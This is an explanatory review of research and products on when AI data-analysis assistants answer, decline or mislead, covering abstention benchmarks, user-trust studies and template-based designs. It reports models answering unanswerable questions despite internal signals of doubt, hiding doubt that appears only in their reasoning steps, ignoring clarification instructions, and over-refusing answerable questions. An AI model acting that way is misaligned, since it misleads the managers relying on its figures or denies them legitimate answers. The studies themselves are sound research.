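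A model that declines whenever its confidence is low will still make confident errors if its confidence is a poor guide to correctness. In Gemma, the confidence measure separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models also responded differently to instructions. A prompt that made GPT-4o decline below a stated level of confidence had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it.

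The second study, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), concerned questions that had no available answer. It tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. The study used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. These included questions about passages that did not contain the answer and questions for which the benchmark's makers had removed a necessary document. Such questions are similar to asking about profit when the schema has no cost column.

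Before writing its first word, a language model gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin a reply such as "I don't know" from the highest score of any other token. A positive difference meant that the model was set to answer. This prediction was correct in 97.6% of cases. The difference was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models contained information about which questions they could not answer. They were still set to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

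To find the source of these scores, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of a model's components and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Typically, only about 5% of the components mattered. Those that pushed the model towards answering were mostly in the earlier layers, while those that pushed it towards declining tended to act later. On an unanswerable question, the push towards answering built up through most of the model, and the later components often failed to reverse it.

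Moderately strengthening the later components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even at a thousand times their normal strength, these components did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions. By contrast, making the components that promoted answering ten times stronger almost stopped the models from declining answerable questions.

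Removing the components that favoured answering made the models more likely to answer, because those components also helped to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The two sets of components therefore do not simply work against each other. The study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which include the join, filter and grain errors described earlier. Its most useful finding for software makers is that a model can contain a usable signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it.

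### Reasoning models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason, which means writing out intermediate steps before the final reply, made them less likely to decline when they should, even though those steps might be expected to expose missing information. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones. Some questions had no known answer, and others rested on a false premise, depended on opinion or concerned events after the model's training. Others were unclear or lacked a necessary detail, such as a question about a dog's medicine that gave the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A model counted as declining if it pointed out the problem or asked for the missing detail.

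The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average, and the problem extended to mathematics and science, the subjects their training emphasized. With more reasoning, s1.1 answered ordinary problems more accurately, but it declined unanswerable ones no more often, and sometimes less. The intermediate steps often contained expressions of doubt that were missing from the final reply, so a user who sees only the final reply would not know about that doubt.

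Kirichenko and colleagues also tested copies of the open model Tülu 3 saved at successive stages of training. In most categories, it declined to answer more often after learning from example replies and human preferences, then less often after a stage that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. This supports Kalai's argument more directly than a survey of benchmarks can, because the reward was part of the training. For questions that lacked a necessary detail, the drop in refusals came earlier, when the model was learning from examples. The researchers suspect that those examples included few such questions.

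Model size made almost no difference across versions of Llama with 8 to 405 billion parameters. A system prompt describing when to decline helped both reasoning and ordinary models. The scores are approximate because the language model that graded the replies agreed with human graders on 88% of a sample.

Later research suggests that the problem comes from how developers train reasoning models, not from reasoning itself. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models contain information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to express it, much as Nguyen and colleagues found in ordinary models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a different reward can improve abstention.

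### Models released in 2026

The models in AbstentionBench are now old, and their successors differ widely. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives results for eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, the models abstained at these rates:

| Models | Share of questions on which they abstained |
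|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
| Gemini models | 6.0% to 6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1% to 48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

The researchers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining became the only correct response. Abstention rates rose by just 5 percentage points on average. Only ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) had increases clearly larger than chance would explain. A high abstention rate thus reflected general caution more than recognition that the answer was missing. An analytical assistant built on such a model would decline many questions it could have answered and still answer some it should have declined.

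This test shows that at least some recent models still tend to answer when none of the options is correct. OpenAI's models were at both extremes, so a buyer cannot infer a model's behaviour from its developer. The test does not compare models before and after reasoning training, so it cannot show whether the effect found in AbstentionBench persists.

Even a model with high accuracy can fail to decline when it should. According to the website Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy yet on the company's knowledge benchmark, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Since the model answered 57% of the questions correctly, the hallucination rate must be a share of the other 43%. On those questions, it seems to have given a wrong answer far more often than it declined.

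## Why users rarely notice the errors

When an assistant runs a faulty query or answers a question it should have declined, the user is often the last person who could catch the mistake. Suppose again that the furniture company's assistant adds up list prices and gives October revenue as $5.1 million instead of $4.2 million. The manager could catch the error if they already knew roughly what the figure should be, read the query, or learned the right figure later.

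The manager expects only that revenue fell. But an assistant that used list prices for October would probably use them for September too. September revenue might then be reported as $5.8 million instead of $4.8 million, and the reply would show a fall of about 12%, almost the same as the true one. The manager could open the query and read it, but would need to know enough SQL to see that it adds up `list_price`, and know that the company's definition of revenue subtracts discounts and refunds. The finance department's accounts may arrive weeks later, and if they count orders by invoice date, the manager would expect the two totals to differ anyway.

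### Knowing what to expect

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested 10 professionals much like this manager. They worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each read eight AI analyses of an invented TV company's sales, all of which had at least one flaw. They saw no code, only a plain-language account of the methods and results, which the researchers had checked for accuracy.

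The study encouraged participants to read carefully. A note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and participants had to restate its methods in their own words. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee. Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions. Many of the flaws required no technical knowledge to spot. For example, most participants did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays.

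Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions, which suggests that users are more likely to miss silent errors such as a missing filter or a forgotten refund column. Some of the participants' objections were also mistaken. For example, one wanted to use more of the data for testing a model than for building it.

Layout affected how many participants noticed one flaw. In the pricing task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Virk and Liu then gave another 18 professionals new versions of the analyses with clearly separated steps. Eight of the nine who saw this layout for the pricing task noticed the flaw. The other nine also saw alternative methods for each step, and only four of them noticed, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. But on four of the other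 tasks, the participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws. These groups were very small. Because every analysis was flawed, the study also can't show whether the warnings and layouts would have made people reject sound work.

People with less experience of data may not look for errors. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, observed 20 people with no training in data analysis as they used ChatGPT to make and interpret charts about films or cars. In 26 of the 60 sessions, ChatGPT produced a chart that was difficult or impossible to interpret, the participant wrote down a false conclusion, or both. Participants still rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 on average. They trusted the output largely because the charts looked clear and ChatGPT seemed to follow instructions well. Several said they doubted the output, but the researchers counted only three attempts to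 check the data or calculations.

Two participants asked how film budgets and takings had changed over time, and each received a line chart. The charts looked almost identical but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had used the yearly average for one and the yearly total for the other. Both calculations can be correct, since a total can rise while the average falls if studios release more films. But each participant saw only one chart and had no reason to suspect that the other calculation would have reversed the trend.

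### Reading the query

In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) tested whether showing the query helps people who know SQL notice errors. Their 20 participants were data professionals and graduate students. Half used a commercial assistant built on GPT-4o, which displayed its query and let them edit it before running it. The other half wrote their own SQL. Both groups answered the same 12 questions using the same databases.

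Participants with the assistant took 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With ten people in each group, this difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Excluding one participant whose assistant repeatedly timed out raises the assistant group's accuracy to 50%. There is no sign in these results that being able to see the query made people more accurate, though they are not strong enough to establish that the assistant made people less accurate.

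In the assistant group, 34 of the 65 wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question asked how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people with the assistant submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

People who wrote their own SQL made the same kind of mistake, and 26 of their 43 wrong answers also looked plausible. Participants also seemed not to know when they had succeeded. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of 11 people thinking aloud, and expressions of satisfaction did not reliably predict a correct answer in either group. Each question came with a hint naming the columns to use, which made the task easier than ordinary work in that respect. A current model would make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but users would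 still have to find the remaining ones.

A manager who can't read SQL needs a plain-language explanation to check a query. The tool in *SQLucid* (2024) explains each step this way and lets the user correct the query by editing the explanation. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, people using it in a study with 30 participants completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% for two earlier tools. It also narrowed the gap between novices and experts.

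Other evidence on explanations is less encouraging. Ipeirotis and Zheng also describe a study by Ning and colleagues in which none of three aids for repairing faulty queries made people significantly faster or more accurate overall than editing the SQL directly. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) reports that explanations helped people locate an error more than they helped them fix it. The least popular aid was a chatbot that suggested repairs, because many of its suggestions were wrong and it gave no explanation to help users check them. Unlike the manager, people repairing a query in a test also know that it needs repair.

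### Learning the right answer later

Feedback can teach people how much to trust an assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers.

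The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how many people switched. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows the results for AI advisers that had always been right or always been wrong:

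| Experiment | Participant's original answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Switched after four correct arguments | Switched after four incorrect arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

In Experiment 3, the adviser's last argument was always false, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer. With feedback, 67% followed an adviser that had always been right until then, and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the adviser's record made no detectable difference without feedback.

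Feedback protected people from a bad adviser but seems to have made them more vulnerable to a good adviser's rare mistakes. A manager who has checked several of an assistant's figures and found them correct could be similarly vulnerable to the first wrong one.

Trust generally started high and fell only when people learned that the adviser had been wrong. Even people who recognized that an adviser was unreliable sometimes followed it. In Experiment 1, participants whose adviser had been wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its final answer.

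Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with a human in 65%. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after being right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% respectively, which is not a significant difference.

Across the experiments, people who already had the right answer were harder to mislead when they were surer of it. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A manager with a firm expectation about revenue could likewise reject a correct figure.

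These experiments differ from analytical work. The questions were short puzzles, and participants earned nothing extra for accuracy. Experiments 1 to 3 used students at one American university, and Experiment 4 used adults recruited online. Most importantly, the researchers had instructed the AI to argue for a given position, even a false one. An analytical assistant usually states a figure without trying to talk the user out of a different one.

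Experiment 3 was a closer match because some participants saw only a one-line statement of the adviser's answer. Far fewer of them switched. Without feedback, 19% switched after four correct hints and 16% after four incorrect ones. However, these participants were about 95% sure of their original answers. The manager asking for October's revenue probably has no original answer, and in that respect is like the unsure participants in Experiment 2, nearly 90% of whom switched.

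### How the wording of a reply affects trust

Without other evidence, people judge an answer partly by how it is written. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from three older language models were correct. Participants saw each question and the model's explanation, but not the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

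The researchers measured how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, picked at random, a participant who saw the models' usual explanations would have rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities would have ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

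Longer explanations increased people's confidence without making them better at spotting errors. An assistant that adds a few sentences about garden furniture to a wrong revenue figure may therefore make the figure more convincing.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how much doubt the explanations expressed. People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the model wrote "I am sure". The researchers spread these phrases evenly across the questions, whether or not the answers were correct, so the expressions of doubt reduced trust in right answers as well as wrong ones.

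When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, participants were better at judging which answers were correct, and their confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, mostly because they lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A manager who learns that a revenue figure is doubtful may not know the right one either, but can ask an analyst.

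### Warnings and help with checking

Software makers often attach a general notice that AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advisers, found that such notices had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. In one study, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In another, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false statements.

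A general notice that answers may be wrong doesn't help the user choose which ones to check. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and the notice prompts a manager to check 10 at random. On average, the manager will find 2 of the 20 errors and spend the other 8 checks on correct answers.

More specific information works better. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately across three types of task. For the furniture company, the warning might be that the assistant often confuses list prices with discounted sales. Source citations and visible inconsistencies also reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

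Another approach is to highlight the words the model is least certain about. Blanchard and colleagues report that this can change people's behaviour, although they consider it harder to put into a product than a general warning. In analytical software it could also miss the error, because a model that copies $5.1 million from a query result may be almost certain of those digits even though the query added up the wrong column.

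Some designs ask users to question the AI's work before accepting it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts in AI-assisted writing and counted both missed errors and unnecessary doubts about correct work. People prompted to consider the assumptions behind the AI's plan judged its work most accurately. Those prompted to consider "what if" questions were less accurate than people who received no prompt, so prompting users to think critically does not always help.

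People with easy access to other sources do not always use them well either. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants were free to look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked an answer depended more on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer, while others checked none. Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, but searching the web was not. People were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong if it had a warm conversational style.

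People who have the data can check a figure more directly. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 readers an article, the dataset behind it and tools for checking its claims, including an automatic fact-checker, a chatbot, a searchable table and a chart builder. Readers mainly used charts to check the AI's conclusions. Their trust grew when different tools agreed and fell when the AI's outputs were inconsistent. Trusting tools because they agree is sensible only if they do not share the same mistake. If the furniture manager charted list prices by month, the bar for October would show $5.1 million and seem to confirm the assistant's answer.

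## Setting limits on which questions are answered

Because users miss many wrong answers, software makers also try to keep assistants from attempting questions they cannot answer. Such questions are common. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic. The study's researchers blamed users' unfamiliarity with the database, the ambiguity of ordinary language, and databases that contain several similar concepts.

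Some questions that an assistant can't answer as asked need only one more detail from the user, while others would need data that the company has never collected. If the assistant gives them all the same refusal, users might not know whether adding a detail would help.

### Kinds of out-of-scope question

The furniture manager could ask any of these kinds of out-of-scope question:

| Kind | The manager's question | The obstacle | A suitable response |
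|---|---|---|---|
| Not about the data | "How should I break the bad news to my team?" | No query could answer it | Decline, and describe what the assistant can do |
| Data absent | "What was our profit margin in October?" | The database has no costs | Decline, name the missing data, and offer revenue |
| Term undefined | "How many big orders did we get?" | The company has never defined a "big order" | Ask for a definition |
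| Ambiguous | "What was our best product line?" | "Best" could mean the most revenue or the most orders | Ask which one the manager means |
| Not permitted | "What was the South region's revenue?" | The manager may see only the North region's records | Decline, and name someone who can help |
| Claim unsupported | "Did our September price rise cause the fall?" | Sales fell after the rise, but other things changed too | Report the fall, and explain that the data cannot establish its cause |

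If a question has several possible meanings, the assistant should ask the user to choose one rather than refuse, since it could then answer the question. It can also ask about a term that has no approved definition, such as "big order". If the manager replies that a big order is one over $10,000, the assistant could count those orders. It should repeat the threshold in its answer, or someone may quote the count as an official company figure.

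Absent data can mean a missing column or a missing value. The schema shows that there is no cost column, but it does not list every value in the existing columns. If the manager asks about office furniture and the company has no product line with that name, the query will find no rows. The software therefore has to check which product lines exist before it reports a zero.

An answer can be wrong even when permissions protect the data. Suppose the manager, who is allowed to see only the North region's orders, asks for the whole company's October revenue. If the database leaves out the other regions without raising an error, it returns $4.2 million for the North region, and the assistant may present that as the company's total. The reply needs to name the region it covers.

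When the data cannot establish a cause, the assistant can still offer the breakdown by product line, as long as it makes clear that the breakdown does not show whether the price rise was responsible. Without that caveat, the breakdown would be another confident answer to a question the manager did not ask.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) includes three other problems in its test of refusals. A question may rest on a false premise, as when the manager asks why revenue rose in October when it did not. The sources may contradict each other, or they may lack the necessary detail, as when the manager asks for sales by hour and the table records only dates. A false premise calls for a correction. If the sources conflict, the assistant could report both figures, and if the hourly data is missing, it could offer daily totals.

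### A warning in the documentation

The easiest way to set a limit is to publish it and rely on users to follow it. Microsoft did this with Excel's COPILOT function, which puts a language model's reply directly into a cell. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (August 2025)* (2025) introduced the function to customers with a Copilot licence who were testing early versions of Excel.

On the function's support page, Microsoft recommended it for summarizing, classifying and writing text, and for making up sample data. Microsoft told users not to use the function for numerical calculations, for looking up data in the workbook, or for tasks with legal, regulatory or compliance implications, such as financial reporting. For calculations, Microsoft recommended ordinary Excel formulas such as SUM and AVERAGE.

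The advice was sound, but nothing on the support page suggests that Excel enforced it. The listed error messages covered problems such as an oversized prompt, a missing licence or more than 100 calculations in ten minutes, but not a request for arithmetic. Excel did block the function in workbooks labelled "Confidential". A colleague who opened someone else's workbook might never have seen the support page. However, Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* reports that every use of the function came with a general notice that AI-generated content may be incorrect.

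Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) announced in August that the company would remove the function on September 14. The function had never left testing. The only reason the notice gave was that the change would "streamline the Copilot experience", and it directed users to the Copilot side pane for similar tasks. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* remarks on the lack of detail. Office Watch adds that Microsoft gave no technical reason and did not make clear whether existing formulas would keep working.

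It is unclear whether the removal happened on schedule. *Função =COPILOT some do Excel em 14 de setembro* (Batista, 2026) still described it as a future change three days after the deadline. Microsoft's notice does not connect the removal to wrong answers, so the removal is not evidence that the warning failed.

### Instructions and question classifiers

A limit can also go into the system prompt. On Databricks' user forum, a customer asked how to make Genie check which revenue measure a user meant. Sravani-Vadali, a Databricks employee, suggested instructing Genie to ask, and never assume, whenever a user types "revenue" without specifying total, net or recurring.

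The model does not always follow such instructions. In *Improving Genie Space via text instructions*, michael365 describes telling Genie to ask what users meant by "weight" or "volume" and to write no SQL until they replied. Genie very often ignored the instruction and acknowledged it only when asked why. One customer's complaint cannot establish a failure rate, but such failures are possible because the instruction is only text in the prompt, which makes some replies more likely without ruling out others.

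Databricks recommends written instructions only when definitions and examples in SQL are not enough, and warns against vague ones such as "Ask clarification questions when asked about sales". According to Databricks' *What is a data agent?*, Genie also asks follow-up questions without a specific instruction when it cannot answer confidently. This may not help with the word "revenue", because a model can choose one of several revenue columns without detecting the ambiguity.

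Another approach is to sort questions before the model writes any SQL. In the design Snowflake described in 2024, a classifier built on a language model gave each question a label, such as ambiguous, unrelated to data, or about data but unanswerable with SQL. Only unambiguous questions that SQL could answer went on to the next step. For the rest, the software suggested similar questions that it could answer. Snowflake's example of an ambiguous question was "What was the best product last year?", asked at a company with several measures of "best".

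Customers can now adjust this step. Snowflake's *Specifying custom instructions in semantic views* (2026) announced in January that customers could store, alongside their approved definitions, instructions for classifying questions and requesting missing details. Snowflake's *Custom instructions in Cortex Analyst* gives the example of an instruction to reject all questions about users and tell people to contact their administrator.

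Blocking a topic protects data less reliably than restricting permissions, because the classifier may not recognize that "Which accounts logged in last week?" is a question about users. If the person asking has no permission to read the table of users, the database will reject the query however they phrase the question. Blocking a topic is therefore a reasonable way to redirect people to a better source, but a poor way to protect confidential records.

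### A test on 80 unanswerable questions

Saxer and colleagues tested how well a model could detect unanswerable questions when its prompt told it to. They used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and a cancer research database with 25 tables and 106 columns. GPT-4o drafted the unanswerable questions, and the researchers selected ten of each of eight kinds. The prompt contained the database schema and rules for when to reply "unanswerable question" instead of writing SQL.

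With the rules alone, the model detected little more than a third of the questions. The researchers then added up to five examples of answerable questions with their SQL, up to five examples of unanswerable questions, or both. Answerable examples alone helped slightly more than unanswerable ones alone, and the combination worked best, with a detection rate of nearly 80%. The results varied widely by kind of question:

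| Kind | Example | Detected, with both sorts of example |
|---|---|---|
| Not a question for SQL | Why a gene causes cancer in some patients but not in others | Nearly all |
| Missing column | The 3D structure of a protein | Nearly all |
| Outside the database's subject | Biomarkers mentioned in Nobel Prize research | Nearly all |
| Missing value | Genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues" | 5 of 10 |
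| Ambiguous column | "The score" for a gene in lung cancer | 3 of 10 |
| Ambiguous value | Genes "linked to growth" | More than for ambiguous columns |
| Ambiguous context | "What are the genes that cause it?" | 10 of 10 |
| Ambiguous comparison | Which biomarkers are "more reliable" | 9 of 10 |

The model did poorly on missing values because its prompt listed the columns but not their full contents. When several columns fitted a question, it often picked one and wrote a query without identifying the ambiguity. The same problem arises when a manager asks for "revenue" and several columns could supply it. Users could more easily recognize as unsuitable the questions that the model handled well, such as a request for a protein's structure.

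The figure of nearly 80% is probably an overestimate. For each test question, the software picked the most similar unanswerable examples from the other 79, so the model often had examples that closely resembled the question. A company's users would ask questions less like the prepared examples. There were also only ten questions of each kind, so one different reply changes the result for that kind by ten percentage points.

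Detecting unanswerable questions did not make the other answers reliable. On a separate set of 99 answerable questions, the model's accuracy was about 50% with the rules alone and about 60% with answerable examples. Adding unanswerable examples did not lower accuracy. When the researchers also let the model correct queries that had failed to run, the database errors disappeared but the number of wrong results rose. Retries similarly did little to reduce silent errors in Necula's test. Newer models would probably do better on both sets.

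### Refusing for the right reason

An assistant can be right to refuse a question but give the wrong reason. If it tells a manager that revenue data are missing when three columns could match the request, the manager may ask the data team for data the company already has. The assistant could instead ask which column the manager means.

Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models, scoring separately whether a model refused and whether it chose the right reason. They began with questions that leading models could answer from a given text, then used language models to introduce flaws into the question or the text. Some flaws were mild enough that the model should still answer. For the rest, it had to refuse and choose one of six reasons: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts could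 not support. An expert who checked samples found 93% of the single-document cases and 88% of the multi-document cases valid.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest in the single-document test, refusing for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the highest score was DeepSeek-R1's 47.4%. In the single-document test, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases with a serious flaw. But it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, and it identified the right reason only 54.1% of the time.

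When models chose the wrong reason, they often chose "missing information", including for many questions that were ambiguous and many that asked for the wrong level of detail. Software that shows users a reason for each refusal could therefore lead them to look for more data when missing data is not the problem.

Claude Sonnet 4 improved by less than one percentage point when it could reason for longer. Training made more difference. The open model OLMo 2 gave more correct refusals when developers trained it on preferences between replies as well as on example replies, and at 7 billion parameters the rate was 3.4 times as high. The test used documents, not databases, and developers have since replaced its leading models. Even so, analytical assistants need different tests for noticing a flaw and for identifying it.

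### A closed set of answerable questions

An assistant limited by an instruction or a classifier can still write a query for almost any question, so the limit relies on a language model's prediction to stop it. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes software that cannot express an unanswerable question, which Wu calls structural abstention. In statistical abstention, by contrast, the software produces a candidate answer and withholds it if the estimated chance that the answer is right is too low.

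The design follows one rule. A component that can make things up may influence which question the software answers, but never which value it returns. A language model can therefore help the user to formulate a question and can word the reply, while ordinary code chooses the query and a database computes the figure. Wu divides the work into four roles:

- The *interpreter* picks out the details in the user's message, such as a product or a city, and leaves the others blank. It may be a language model, but it must not fill gaps with guesses.
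- The *elicitor* chooses which missing detail to ask for and words the question. It may also be a language model, because an irrelevant question costs the user only a little time.
- The *grounder* checks whether the details add up to a question on the approved list. It must return either a question from the list or a failure, never the nearest approximation.
- The *compiler* turns the question into a query. The same question must always produce the same query.

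The grounder and the compiler have to be ordinary code. Wu argues that a language model could not serve as the grounder because other software could not tell its failures from its answers. This is too strong, since the model in Saxer's test signalled failure with a fixed phrase that a program could detect. But the model had to predict when to use that phrase and often omitted it when it was needed, whereas ordinary code can check a question against a list and report failure whenever nothing matches.

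After the grounder runs and before the compiler does, the software restates the question in everyday language, and the user has to agree before the database computes anything. This step resembles the plain-language explanations in SQLucid, except that the user checks the question before seeing a figure that might make it look right.

### One request answered and one refused

Wu led development of a system of this kind at Apple, where retail sales staff used it for about two years. Its approved list had a few thousand templates, which were questions with blanks for details such as product, place and date. Each template also recorded which table to use, which column each blank referred to, and how to add up the results. Someone who knew the data made those choices once, when writing the template.

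In one of Wu's examples, the system reaches an answerable question in these steps:

1. The user types "sales". The interpreter records a measure but no product or place. No template fits yet, so the elicitor asks for more details.
2. The user types "phones, premium-tier stores, Riverton", and the interpreter adds the product family, class of store and city.
3. The grounder finds a template with blanks for exactly these details.
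4. The system asks whether the user means "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?"
5. If the user agrees, the compiler writes the SQL from the template, the database computes the sales, and the system puts them into a sentence.

The refusal begins with a small change. This time the user asks for "premium-tier and standard authorized stores" in Riverton. In this company's data, a store can belong to both classes. Suppose Riverton has three stores:

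| Store | Class | Phones sold |
|---|---|---|
| A | Premium only | 100 |
| B | Premium and standard | 200 |
| C | Standard only | 50 |

The premium stores sold 300 phones and the standard stores sold 250. These add up to 550, but the three stores sold only 350 in total, because store B is in both classes and gets counted twice. An ordinary text-to-SQL model could easily write a query that returns 550. Wu's system detects that the two classes conflict, replies that it can handle only one at a time, and waits for the user to choose.

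Wu argues that the original request has no correct answer, because even counting each store once would impose an interpretation the user had not chosen. That seems debatable, since most people who asked for both classes would probably want the 350. A template for stores in either class could supply that number, with the confirmation stating that each store counts once. The system refused because nobody had written such a template, so the refusal reflects a gap in the list of templates as much as a problem with the question.

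If the details never match a listed question, the system stops asking and suggests the nearest questions it can answer. This would happen with the furniture manager's question about October's profit margin. The database has no costs, so nobody could have written a correct template for that question, and the system could not generate the faulty query that returned 82%. The manager might instead see suggested questions about revenue or refunds.

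### When the design is worth its cost

Wu gives three conditions for using a closed set:

- **Users treat the output as fact.** They cannot or will not inspect the query. If they can, as an analyst might, Wu considers ordinary text-to-SQL the better choice because the user can check it.
- **The questions repeat.** The same few forms recur with different products, places and dates. If every question is new, the software will mostly refuse.
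- **An error costs more than a refusal.** A wrong revenue figure may enter a budget, while a refusal may mean waiting for an analyst. In brainstorming, a refusal is often worse.

The manager's monthly revenue question meets all three conditions, but "Why did it fall?" does not, because the next useful query depends on the result of the last one. None of the conditions holds for an analyst who explores unfamiliar problems and reads SQL fluently, and Wu accepts that the closed set would only hinder that analyst.

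Wu also sketches versions for hospital wards and company finance, but nobody has built them. They show how much the confirmation depends on the field. A ward manager who asks how many beds were free overnight needs to see when the shift began and ended. In finance, the confirmation has to state the accounting basis, and Wu warns that a confirmation without it is worse than none because it gives false assurance.

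### Errors that can still get through

The confirmation protects only users who read it carefully. A manager who asks for the same figure every Monday may soon agree without looking. Even a careful reader can miss what the sentence leaves out. The professionals in Virk and Liu's study noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. Wu's example "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?" contains no date, so a user who agrees to it does not learn whether the figures will cover a day or a year.

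Another of Wu's examples shows no confirmation. The user types "phone sales in Riverton", and the system replies with a total for a single day that the user did not specify. The system could also fill in a missing city from the user's earlier questions. This saves time when the guess is right, but the user has no chance to correct a guess that the confirmation leaves out.

An error in a template repeats silently every time the template is used. If the repair shop's template contained the grain error described earlier, every manager who asked would get 6 repair orders instead of 3. The confirmation would not reveal the error, because "How many repair orders did we close in October?" is exactly what the manager meant. The error would at least be easier to trace than one by a language model, since the same question always produces the same query, and correcting the template would correct the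 answer for everyone. Wu acknowledges that the design still requires trust, which shifts to the writing of the template.

Wu's rule allows a language model to word the reply, but the model can also produce figures at that step, as it did with the 12.5% in the furniture manager's reply. The guarantee that no figure comes from a language model holds only if ordinary code inserts the numbers. Wu's system did this by filling in a sentence based on the confirmed question. Software that lets a model write the whole reply would need a separate check on its figures.

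A template-based system can answer only the kinds of question that people have written templates for. At Apple, a few forms of question made up most of the demand, so the first few hundred templates covered most of it, and each further template served fewer people. Developing the deterministic part of the system still took about a year. Users who could already phrase a precise question also had to spend time on a confirmation they did not need.

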